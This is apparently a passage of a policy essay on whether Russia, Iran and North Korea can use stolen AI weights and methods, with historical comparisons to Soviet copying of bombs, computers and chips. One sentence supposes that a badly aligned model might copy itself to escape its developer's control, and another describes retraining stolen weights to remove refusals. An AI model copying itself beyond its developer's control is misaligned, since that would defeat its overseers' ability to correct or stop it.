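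Outsiders can check very little of this. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published in January 2024 by a website that specialises in the country, calls assessments of its current capabilities "extremely speculative". It examines a 2022 paper in which two North Korean researchers described a war game where software learned to fight by trial and error. The software earned rewards for winning, for landing a high share of the shells it fired, and for surviving a long time. The researchers did not explain what the software controlled or what the simulated battlefield was like. Readers can guess that the work reflects an interest in artillery, but they can't tell how well the program performed.

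Commercial claims are also hard to judge. In 2020 a North Korean company launched two mobile phones that it said could recognise fingerprints, voices, faces and text with neural networks. 38 North's only evidence for these features was the company's own claim and a flyer.

Publications can overstate or understate a country's AI capabilities. Academics describe systems that are never used outside the laboratory, while military units have good reason to keep their best work secret. North Korea could therefore have better surveillance or targeting software than what appears in its journals. It is far less likely to have a secret frontier model because of the chips that would require.

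### Whether a year's lag is small

If Gref is right, Russia is about a year behind the United States in AI. That looks like a success compared with chipmaking. Russian firms hope to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, but TSMC was already mass-producing them in 2011. It is therefore unclear whether Russia's absence from the AI frontier needs much explaining.

For many purposes, a one-year lag matters little. A ministry that wants to summarise documents or answer citizens' letters, for example, would hardly notice the difference between the best model of late 2025 and the best of late 2026.

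The lag matters much more when the work is hard or someone else has a newer model. GigaChat's own results on Terminal-Bench rose from 30% of tasks completed to 71% in a single generation. If a software company uses this year's best model to find weaknesses in its code, an attacker using last year's will mostly find ones the company has already fixed.

Russian developers may be a year behind, but Russian users need not be, since they can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. On performance alone, they have little reason to prefer GigaChat 4, but it appeals because Russians control it. "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," Putin told an AI conference in November 2025. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. That seems a fair description of who buys it, though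 it understates the quality of the engineering.

None of the three states has a frontier model. Russia reproduces frontier results about a year late, with help from published techniques such as DeepSeek's method for handling long texts. Nobody outside Iran and North Korea has seen evidence that either country can train a large model.

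## Absorptive capacity: what a state needs before it can use copied technology

Russian, Iranian and North Korean engineers can all read DeepSeek's papers, but as far as outsiders can tell, only the Russians have used them to build a large model. Management scholars attribute differences like this to absorptive capacity. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

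### Why copying takes prior knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal began with how individuals learn. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood programming concepts. An organisation needs more than one person with relevant prior knowledge. A company may have a "gatekeeper", an expert who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues, but the colleagues still have to know enough to understand the explanation. If a spy brings home a file on a subject that nobody there works on, there is no one who can use it.

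Firms usually acquire this background by doing research. Cohen and Levinthal argue that research spending produces both new knowledge and the ability to understand other people's. In their model, a firm's own research matters more to its absorptive capacity when outside knowledge is hard to learn. If using that knowledge took no special expertise, the firm's own research would add nothing to this capacity. Copying is therefore a poor substitute for research in a difficult field, because a firm that does no research will struggle to copy.

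A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new knowledge from it, a condition Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". It can't tell which advances matter, so it sees little reason to invest, and the longer it waits, the more it has to learn. Hiring experts helps only to a limited extent, because newcomers need time to learn how the firm works. This theory is about companies. A dictator can order a research programme whether or not anyone under him sees the point, but his researchers will still need just as long to learn the field.

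In a later article also called *Absorptive Capacity*, Zahra and George (2002) separated potential capacity from realised capacity. An organisation has potential capacity if it can acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity if it can combine that knowledge with its own and make something useful from it. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry, applied this to Chinese policy in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development* (2014), matching the steps to an official formula, "introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate". According to a 2006 assessment, China had about 400 centres with some 50,000 staff for the digesting step alone, and most of what they analysed came from open sources. China had more trouble at the end of the process, because its factories lacked the precision to make many advanced products.

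An intelligence service can only acquire technology, and the records of the SVR, the Mabna hackers and TraderTraitor are evidence only of skill at acquisition.

### Know-how that is not in the files

Some knowledge is never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and said that we know more than we can tell. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) repeats the example of an employee with thirty years in manufacturing, who will probably recognise that one design detail is easier to make than another but may not be able to say exactly why.

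Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. Fogbank is a classified material in some of the US Navy's nuclear warheads. When the United States needed more, from the 1990s on, it found few records of the 1980s production process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli write that recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. They also cite an estimate that restarting production of the F-22 stealth fighter, which had ended only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

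A state that steals designs is worse placed than either of those American teams. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out technical details, or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. People pass on tacit knowledge best face to face, so China has recruited engineers and scientists who used to work for Western aerospace organisations. But more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, America's newer stealth fighter, so any one recruit knows only a small fraction of how to build it.

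### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli use these ideas to argue that copying advanced weapons has become far harder since about 1900. Copying saves a latecomer time and money only if it can easily acquire the skills to use a foreign design and the original maker's know-how spreads easily. They think growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each extra part can interfere with the others, and the tolerances are tiny. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it visible to radar.

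Their main evidence is a comparison of two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had been building battleships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. Germany still produced equally good ships within three to five years, because its industry already had most of the necessary skills. Krupp's steelworks, for instance, made six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

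China had far more help developing the J-20, its answer to the F-22. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble Su-27 fighters. Between 2010 and 2015, China spent about $22 billion developing its own engine. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began. It had underpowered engines because the intended engines were not ready, and one of those had exploded in a ground test.

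The Gillis also argue that China did not save much money. They estimate that the J-20 costs 14 to 20% less than the F-22, but the difference is 16 to 30% at the prices they quote, which are $100 million to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22.

China has since solved much of its engine problem. The aviation site TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China's J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* (2024) reports that all of the country's main combat aircraft now fly with Chinese engines, and that the new WS-15 may give the J-20 more thrust than the F-22. In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A flying with what looked like WS-15s, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026). Bronk (2026), in *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats*, judges that Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different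 level of threat to American dominance in 2025 than in 2020. According to his figures, as given in Firstpost's *More 5th-generation fighter jets with China, more combat-hardened pilots in Russia*, J-20 production rose from about 20 a year to 120 over those five years.

The Gillis wrote that China was not destined to fail, but that it could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time. The WS-15 would refute a claim that China could not catch up at all, but it fits theirs well enough, since its development goes back to the 1990s.

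But the comparison cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effect of starting further behind. Germany was already building battleships, if inferior ones, when Dreadnought appeared, whereas the only combat aircraft China could make when it started on a stealth fighter were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Part of the difference between Germany's five years and China's twenty must come from China's much larger initial gap. The F-22 took about twenty years from the start of the project to service. If China began decades behind the United States and then needed about as long for the J-20, foreign knowledge may have helped it a great deal.

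### From a stolen file to a product

Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, look at hacking in particular and follow stolen data through acquisition, absorption and application. By application they mean that the thief's product performs well against competitors. A state can lose value at each step. Files may sit in an agency that doesn't understand them, reach engineers who can't build what they describe, or result in a product that rivals have already surpassed. They doubted that China's hacking, though impressive, gave the country a meaningful strategic advantage, and they thought relying on it too much could hold China back.

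That seems to conflict with MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), which attributes most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology. But China has also acquired foreign technology through purchases, licences and joint ventures. These come with spare parts, working examples and people who can answer questions, all of which hacked files usually lack.

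A state can fail to use stolen technology because it lacks one type of machine. An American spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. According to Gilli and Gilli, Soviet factories could not use the information because they had no computer-controlled milling machines that were accurate enough.

Smuggling can be enough when a state lacks only a machine that someone is willing to sell. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought milling machines for submarine propellers from Japan's Toshiba Machine, with controls from a Norwegian firm, in breach of Western export rules. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although some of the quieting seems to have begun earlier.

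### Soviet computers

The Soviet Union had more trouble with computing, despite decades of stealing technology. The KGB set up a department in 1963 solely to steal foreign technology, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down*. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* describes an immense, centrally directed effort, based on a 1982 CIA report. The effort used intercepted communications, scientific exchanges, communist-owned firms in the West and agents in industry.

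The largest copying project targeted IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in April 1964. They ranged from small to large and could all run the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to build a compatible family with its East European allies, and called it the Unified System. The engineers had IBM's manuals, much of its software, and a few machines that had reached the bloc through other countries.

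Soviet engineers copied the architecture of IBM's System/360, meaning the set of instructions the computer can execute. They designed their own circuits to carry out those instructions, because Soviet components would not have allowed a wire-by-wire copy. This let them run IBM's software, which had taken thousands of programmer-years to write. The first Soviet model, the ES-1020, reached users in about 1972, eight years after IBM announced the System/360 and two years after it introduced the successor, System/370.

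The Unified System was a partial success. Soviet institutions had been using many incompatible machines with very little software, and it gave them a common standard and a large library of programs. The bloc eventually built thousands of the computers. They were often unreliable, particularly the disk drives and other attached equipment, and their users could not count on the kind of support IBM's customers got.

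Copying IBM also drew engineers and money away from Soviet designs. Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading computer designer, opposed it. The Soviet Union arguably locked itself out of later advances, since engineers who spend their careers reproducing another company's old machine get little practice at inventing a new one. But Lebedev's side never got the chance to show it could do better, and the factories' poor components would have held back his machines as well.

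Chips were harder still to copy. Chris Miller writes in *Chip War* (2022) that in the 1960s the official in charge of Soviet electronics ordered his engineers to copy an American chip exactly, and gave them three months. Engineers can learn a chip's layout by opening it and photographing each layer, but the photographs don't show how hot the factory ran its furnaces, how pure its chemicals were, or how its staff kept dust away. A factory that gets these wrong can still make a few working chips, but most of each batch will be scrap.

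American firms were doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, so a copy that was five years behind had less than a fifth as many as the newest American chips. Intel released its 8080 processor in 1974. The earliest Soviet computer known to have used a copy of it dates from 1979, a year after Intel released the much more powerful 8086.

The Australian institute's article says that about half of the military secrets stolen during the Cold War were useless to Soviet planners because the technology was too advanced for them. The article doesn't explain where this estimate comes from, so the estimate is only a rough guide. Usable secrets can still be worth a lot. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched East German informants' reports to productivity in each industry. They found that industrial espionage narrowed the gap with West Germany and helped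 most in industries already close to the West German level.

### The atomic bomb, North Korea's weapons and Iran's drones

Other copied technologies worked well. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans tested theirs. Soviet spies had supplied some 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately described the bomb's design, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

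The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. He also argues that Soviet physicists could use what the spies sent because they were already so advanced. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether the intelligence saved much time, since the physicists checked and adapted everything so laboriously, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. Both views are consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's argument. The theft brought forward by perhaps two or three years a bomb that Soviet scientists could have built anyway.

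North Korea is a more awkward case, because it was poor, isolated and, in the 1990s, starving. It nevertheless built nuclear weapons and missiles that can reach the United States, and it relied heavily on foreign designs:

- Its plutonium comes from a reactor at Yongbyon that started up in 1986 and follows a British design of the 1950s, which Britain had declassified.
- Its missile programme grew out of Soviet Scuds, a type from the 1960s, which it got from Egypt in about 1980. It was test-flying its own copies by 1984.
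- Its uranium programme used centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that separate the useful kind of uranium) from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had himself taken the technology from the Netherlands in the 1970s. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a hall that it said held 2,000 of them.

North Korea's weapons programs advanced slowly. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, produced an explosion of less than a kiloton and was probably a partial failure. The country first flew an intercontinental missile in 2017, more than thirty years after its first Scud copies.

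Like North Korea, Libya bought from Khan's network, which sold it centrifuges, parts for many more, and a bomb design. Libya had oil money but too few engineers, and it never got an enrichment plant running. When it gave up the programme at the end of 2003, inspectors found some of the equipment still in its crates. Libya's government was less determined than North Korea's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having too few engineers, but Libya's failure is hard to blame on a lack of access to foreign technology.

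In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone almost intact, and it later displayed and flew aircraft that looked very similar. But the Iranian drone that has mattered most in war is the Shahed-136, a small, propeller-driven flying bomb with almost no stealth. Its engine closely follows a German design, and its electronics are ordinary commercial parts, many of them from American companies. It is slow and fairly easy to shoot down, but it is cheap enough for an attacker to launch hundreds in a night, and American engineers have since copied it.

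### What made these technologies easier to absorb

Determination cannot fully explain why these governments succeeded in building nuclear weapons. All of them badly wanted the weapons. Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of the bomb, and North Korea kept funding its programme through a famine. But the Soviet leadership also cared a great deal about computers and chips, which its armed forces needed, and the country fell behind in that field despite having the same spies and many equally good scientists.

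The clearest difference between the atomic bomb and a chip is how quickly a copy becomes outdated. The bomb that the Americans tested in 1945 would destroy a city just as thoroughly today, so a state that copies it slowly still ends up with an effective deterrent. A chip loses much of its value when a rival makes a better one. Copying the Intel 8080 in five years was difficult, but the Soviet factories that did it were still falling behind.

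Quantity matters too. A state can make a few dozen warheads almost by hand, at enormous expense, and throw away the defective parts. A computer industry needs millions of chips at prices that factories and offices can afford, and making them that way requires routine precision that Soviet industry rarely managed.

North Korea also benefited from copying old technology. By the time it built its reactor, scientists had published a great deal about such reactors, including some of what had been tacit knowledge in the 1950s. After the Soviet collapse, it could hire unemployed missile engineers. Drone makers today have an even easier task because they can order most of their parts from commercial suppliers.

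AI meets some of these conditions. Much of the technology becomes public within months through papers and open-weight models. A ministry that needs software to sort intercepted messages has a fixed target, and open-weight models already meet it. Stolen weights are also a finished product, so the thief does not have to build the model from a plan.

Frontier AI, however, advances faster than chips did in the Soviet era, and keeping up requires large numbers of the newest and most closely controlled parts. In both respects it is far more like the System/360 than the atomic bomb. None of the three governments has visibly given AI the priority that Stalin gave nuclear weapons. Even if one did, it would have to sustain that priority indefinitely, whereas Stalin needed only one successful test.

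### What Russia can and cannot absorb

The war in Ukraine is a recent test of Russia's absorptive capacity, because Russia is receiving large amounts of foreign help. *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia readily absorbs equipment but stalls when help requires its army to reorganise.

Russia's adoption of Iran's Shahed drone is the best example of easy absorption. Iran began delivering the drones in August 2022, and by February 2023 the two countries were planning a factory in Russia. Russia now makes nearly 90% of its own version, the Geran, at home. It has improved the navigation, lowered the cost, and finished a contract for 6,000 drones ahead of schedule. Components from China have also been easy to use, because many are the same Western parts that Russian designers had always relied on. Western governments try hardest to keep certain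 parts from Russia, and China's share of Russia's imports of those parts rose from 54.3% in 2022 to 84.6% in 2025.

Russia has done less with Chinese satellite images. Its own fleet has only about six imaging satellites, so the images should be very valuable. But someone has to find small targets in them, and then an officer has to approve a strike before the target moves. CSIS finds no sign that Russia has automated the search. Drone video is easier to process, and there the main delay is approval, because in the Russian army it has to come from battalion level. In Ukraine a company, platoon or squad can often decide for itself. In June 2026 Ukrainian drone operators attacked launch sites at Donetsk airport using coordinates they received about 15 minutes after a satellite took the pictures.

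Russia has also found North Korea's shells easier to use than its soldiers. It has fired the shells in enormous numbers, despite early problems with quality. The soldiers appear to fight only in their own brigades, and in December 2024 some of them shot at a Chechen unit on their own side and killed eight men.

CSIS attributes these failures to rigid institutions, in which commanders reward loyalty and treat initiative as a threat. It adds that Ukraine's Western donors demanded reforms in return for aid, while Russia's partners ask for none. This is plausible, but some of the evidence also fits simpler explanations. CSIS itself notes that Russia has too few satellites to supply the images needed to train its own recognition software, which is a shortage of equipment. Any army would struggle to fight beside thousands of foreigners who don't speak its language. Russia can also reorganise when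 it has to. In 2024 it created Rubicon, a unit that gathered expert drone operators from across the army and helped to drive Ukrainian forces out of Kursk, though its methods have been slow to spread.

The CSIS study is also about an army, whereas Sber and Yandex are companies that compete for customers and have quickly adopted Chinese techniques. Its findings are therefore a better guide to how well Russia's armed forces would use an advanced model than to whether Russian engineers could build one.

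## What stolen weights and methods would give such a state

A state that stole weights would have a finished model, which it could use as soon as it had the chips to run it. If it stole methods, its engineers would have to build something with them first, but could then use them to improve one model after another. In 2024 RAND described weights as an AI organisation's "crown jewels". Two years later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, argued that some algorithmic insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model, because they help a thief build frontier AI rather than just use one example of it. This is expert judgement, as they do not estimate what any particular theft would be worth.

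### What weights give, and for how long

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it privately, retrain it and ignore the developer's rules. AI companies monitor customers' requests for signs of misuse and train their models to refuse dangerous ones. They cannot monitor a copy on someone else's machines, and whoever holds that copy can retrain it to stop refusing.

The weights reveal much less about how to make another model. Banerjee thinks they show the architecture, meaning how the model's layers fit together, and little else. They don't include the training data, the scoring systems for reinforcement learning, or the results of failed experiments. He makes an exception for a model trained on its laboratory's internal documents, because a thief might learn the laboratory's secrets by questioning it. A reader of his essay doubted that current models were trained on such documents, and outsiders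 cannot check.

A thief can improve a stolen model with more post-training, but only to a limited extent. When the laboratory replaces the model with a better one, a thief who can't build a successor has to steal again. Banerjee points out that laboratories would probably tighten their security after a theft, so the thief might get only one chance.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord values stolen weights at what the thief would otherwise spend to train an equally good model. He estimates that this cost falls about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. The weights of a model that cost $400 million to train would therefore be worth $100 million after one year and $25 million after two.

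That measure makes sense for a state that could otherwise train the model itself. Iran and North Korea almost certainly could not, and Russia could do it only about a year late. Their practical alternative to theft is to download a free open-weight model. Stolen weights are therefore valuable to them only for capabilities that the best free model lacks, and this advantage disappears once free models catch up.

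### The chips needed to run a copy

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and AI servers usually contain eight chips, so one copy of the model would need two servers, or sixteen chips. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the model's intermediate calculations and a running record of each conversation.

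Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, fits this example almost exactly. It has a trillion parameters at one byte each. vLLM is a free program for running AI models, and its developers' guide, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, lists sixteen chips as the smallest set-up on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China.

Sixteen chips can do a lot of office work. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* reports a test on sixteen H200s, which are newer and have more memory. The testers sent 16 requests at once, each about as long as a 6,000-word document, and the model answered them all in 47 seconds, writing roughly 750 words for each. At that rate it would process about 29,000 documents a day.

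A leading American model is probably bigger. If its weights took up four terabytes, in line with Toner's "several", one copy would need about 64 H100s at the same ratio. Chips with more memory reduce the number. Nvidia's competitor AMD ran the newer Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, on eight of its MI355X chips. A state's intelligence service could therefore run a stolen model for its own analysts with very little hardware by the AI industry's standards.

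Serving businesses takes more chips. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), customers of the cloud business of MTS, a Russian telecoms company, used about 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, or 2.2 billion a day. At the speed in vLLM's test, this traffic would occupy about 130 H200s if MTS counts both requests and answers, or about 1,200 if it counts only answers.

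Serving consumers would take even more chips. If ten million people each received 5,000 tokens of answers a day, a service running at the speed in vLLM's test would need about 27,000 H200s. The real number could be several times lower, because a large installation is more efficient than a small one. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes spreading the model over 128 H200s. Each chip then holds a smaller part of the model, which leaves more memory for conversations and lets it work on more requests at once. But people ask most of their questions during the day, and the service needs enough chips for the busiest hour.

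Ord concludes that a thief who used a model as widely as people use today's leading ones would spend much more on running it than the theft had saved on training. His scenario assumes that training budgets stop growing while models become a hundred times more expensive to run, but training budgets are still growing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. Even so, running costs make stolen weights a poor foundation for a national AI industry, though they are a much smaller obstacle for a single secret office with a few dozen chips.

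### What stolen methods are worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of methods with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A thief who obtained the technique before researchers published it in 2017 could have made every language model he trained afterwards more helpful, although the technique alone would not have given him a usable model.

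He would also have lost his advantage when the researchers published. A secret can expire when someone finds a better technique or independently discovers the same one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. If a state needs two years to hire a team and obtain chips, many of its stolen methods will have expired by then.

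Stolen methods differ in what a state needs to use them. A better way to choose data for a training run on tens of thousands of chips is no use to a state without those chips. Methods for post-training, or for running a finished model, take much less computing power to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to get more out of publicly available models without training their own. Such methods would probably be the most useful for Russia, Iran and North Korea to steal, because all three can download a strong model to apply them to.

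Some of these techniques involve changing only a few characters. In vLLM's test on H200s, engineers changed one setting, which controls how the chips divide up the record of each conversation, and the model's output on the same chips rose by a third, from 255 to 339 tokens a second. This change is described in a public guide. A laboratory's secret methods may be better than the published ones, but a state that stole them would gain only the improvement over what is already public.

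A state that cannot make full use of a stolen method may still use it to fill one particular gap, or may be able to sell it or pass it on to a better-equipped partner. China would be the obvious customer. No such deal in AI secrets is public, and methods are hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge information until he has seen it, and by then he no longer needs to pay for it. A hacker who doesn't understand the method also can't answer a buyer's questions about it. Weights are easier to sell because the seller can let the buyer try the model first.

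People can carry know-how that documents leave out. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* reports that some of the country's IT workers seek jobs at AI companies, which give them training as well as wages, and that some have permission to steal intellectual property from employers. One worker interviewed with an AI-focused organisation on the same day that about 20 other companies, all offering AI development jobs, showed interest in him. This account comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, and 38 North does not identify any AI method that a worker has brought home. If that does happen, a few years at an ordinary AI company might teach a North Korean engineer more than stolen files would.

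### Why a state might want the weights

Banerjee lists seven possible reasons for stealing the weights of a frontier model. He says he dictated the list in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, but it covers the ground well. Two of the entries have little to do with governments. Activists might steal a model to publish it, and a badly aligned model might copy itself to escape its developer's control. The other five could apply to a state:

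- **Selling public access to the model.** Banerjee expects no profit, even if the model was previously unreleased, because the victim could release it too and undercut the thief.
- **Learning how the developer builds models.** He expects little from the weights alone, though a thief who can reach the weights has probably taken other secrets as well.
- **Removing the safeguards.** The thief could then use the model for mass surveillance or for developing weapons.
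- **Selling the weights to another state.** A buyer might pay more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind.
- **Getting a model before its release.** He sees decent value in this if the model speeds up AI research.

Money is a weak motive for North Korea in particular. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 still hold $2.4 billion in currencies that no issuer can freeze. That is 24 times Banerjee's $100 million, and they did not need to find a government buyer. Removing safeguards is a better motive, but open-weight models already allow it.

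An unreleased model is the most interesting target. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal model that makes its AI research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, and perhaps overtake the leaders. This would help only a country with a serious research programme. Russia, which has established teams at Sber and Yandex, would probably gain something, but North Korea would have much less research to speed up. The stolen model would also compete with research experiments for the same chips.

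Unlike a stolen fighter or mainframe, a stolen AI model could also supply some of the expertise that its thief lacks. It can explain research papers, write code and help find the fault in a failed training run. So far this does not seem to have been enough. Iran and North Korea have had access to capable open-weight models for nearly two years, and neither has publicly shown a large model of its own. A model that could do most of an AI researcher's job would help much more, but it would not supply the chips.

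If a government offered a stolen model to the public, the developer could probably recognise it. For example, Banerjee suggests that the developer could train the model beforehand to respond to a secret phrase. A government that wanted to avoid a diplomatic crisis would therefore have to restrict the model to a small group of users, which would suit spying and weapons design better than wider economic use.

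### Open-weight models as a test

Some companies publish their models' weights, which gives Russia, Iran and North Korea something close to what they would get by theft. How the three states have used these models therefore roughly indicates how they would use stolen ones.

The free models are close to the frontier, but the gap varies by task. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general ability, a gap about the size of the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute also estimated the lag in hacking, at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

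*How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found that open models lag the frontier by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work. Even with a ten-month lag, anyone can download a model that would have been at the frontier less than a year earlier.

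T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, took Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, trained it further on Russian text, code and its own data, and published the resulting models in late 2024. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports the bank's estimate that starting from an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. For its next model, T-Pro 2.0, the bank switched to Qwen 3. It already had the weights of Qwen 2.5 and engineers who knew that model well, but it still relied on Alibaba for a better base model.

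Yandex trained Alice AI Foundation LLM from scratch, so the Russia Program's further claim that Russian companies can adapt models but cannot train them from scratch is too strong. The model is respectable but small. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, it tied in olympiad mathematics with a Qwen model that has less than half as many parameters. For many purposes, Russian developers still get better value by starting with someone else's model.

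Customers of Russian AI companies often use foreign models instead of Russian ones. Meduza reports that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS processed 7.5% of tokens on Yandex's cloud platform for businesses in the first half of 2026. Qwen and DeepSeek bring the foreign share to at least 42%. The platform's head said that use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold in a year. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that Alibaba improved Qwen by distilling American models, customers who use Qwen also get some of the benefit of that distillation.

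The Russian armed forces use the same models. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that developers adapt Qwen, Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral for military use, and run them on closed networks. Russian specialists rate the military's image recognition at 6 to 9 but its text analysis at only 1 to 3, on a scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use).

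The low score for text is surprising, because Qwen and Llama are best at handling text. The army also has plenty of use for this ability, since commanders and their staffs spend more than 55% of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. CSIS blames technical difficulties with Russian military language and a lack of AI tools that have passed the security certification the armed forces require. Better weights would not solve the certification problem, which is procedural. However, CSIS works from military journals and Telegram channels, so it could have missed a secret system that works well.

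Iran describes its national AI platform as open-source. CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, an Iranian government announcement, says that 38 companies supported the project and that it has its own cluster of AI chips, but does not name the models on the platform. At the unveiling, Vice-President Afshin described a large Persian-language model as a future plan, which suggests that the platform did not yet have one. Foreign open-weight models would be the natural substitute, and Iranian developers know how to use them, as Part did when it adapted Llama to make Dorna.

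North Korea has long taken free software. 38 North describes its hackers as opportunists who prefer the easiest route over original development and have reused open-source projects with minimal changes. The models Genians found on Kimsuky's server fit that pattern.

Near-frontier weights are available to all three states. They are known to be used widely in Russia and to some extent in Iran and North Korea, but none of the three is known to have built a frontier model. This is what one would expect if weights provide a model but not the ability to make a better one.

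### Where the test differs from a real theft

A stolen model might be much better than an open-weight one, especially if its laboratory had not released it. How the three states use last spring's AI capabilities is weak evidence of what they would do with next year's.

Open weights are also available to everyone else. The companies a Russian hacker wants to attack can download Kimi K3 just as he can, and many of them already pay for something better. Only the thief and the developer would have a stolen, unreleased model. The thief could use it to read documents or find software flaws in ways that nobody else had prepared for. The test cannot measure the value of this surprise.

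The test also makes stolen weights look easier to use than they would be. Open-weight models come with instructions, free software and thousands of users who discuss problems online. AMD, for example, published instructions for running Kimi K3 as soon as the model came out. A laboratory's private model has none of this, and it may depend on the laboratory's own software or on unusual chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself. A competent team could probably get stolen weights working, but it would take longer than with an open-weight model.

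Free models also remove much of the reason to build a frontier model. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia is not competing for frontier AI. In its national strategy, Russia names the United States and China as the leaders, acknowledges its own limited access to computing power, and concentrates on applying models that others have built. Russia's failure to turn Qwen into a frontier model may therefore reflect a sensible choice as much as an inability, though the two are hard to separate because the choice is partly due to a shortage of chips.

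The test is even less informative about stolen methods. Open-weight developers publish papers, but not everything they learned from their experiments. A thief inside a leading laboratory could take the weights, the training code and the researchers' notes, and no state has ever legally received all three together.

### Hacking, propaganda and surveillance

Much of what these governments want from AI does not require the best model. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, by Recorded Future, an American company that tracks hackers and propaganda, argues that Iran's strength during the war came from familiar methods such as drones, proxies and hacking, some of which AI made faster and cheaper.

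Surveillance needs the least advanced technology. Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network cited by Recorded Future, found from leaked company records that Iran's security services have used FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system, since 2019. A Russian firm licensed it to an Iranian start-up, and a company run by a member of the IRGC later distributed it more widely. The investigators could not confirm that the authorities used it against the protesters of January 2026, though an Iranian cybersecurity researcher thinks they did. Chinese companies supplied many of the cameras. Iran did not have to steal any of this technology, and the system was in place years before the current generation of AI models.

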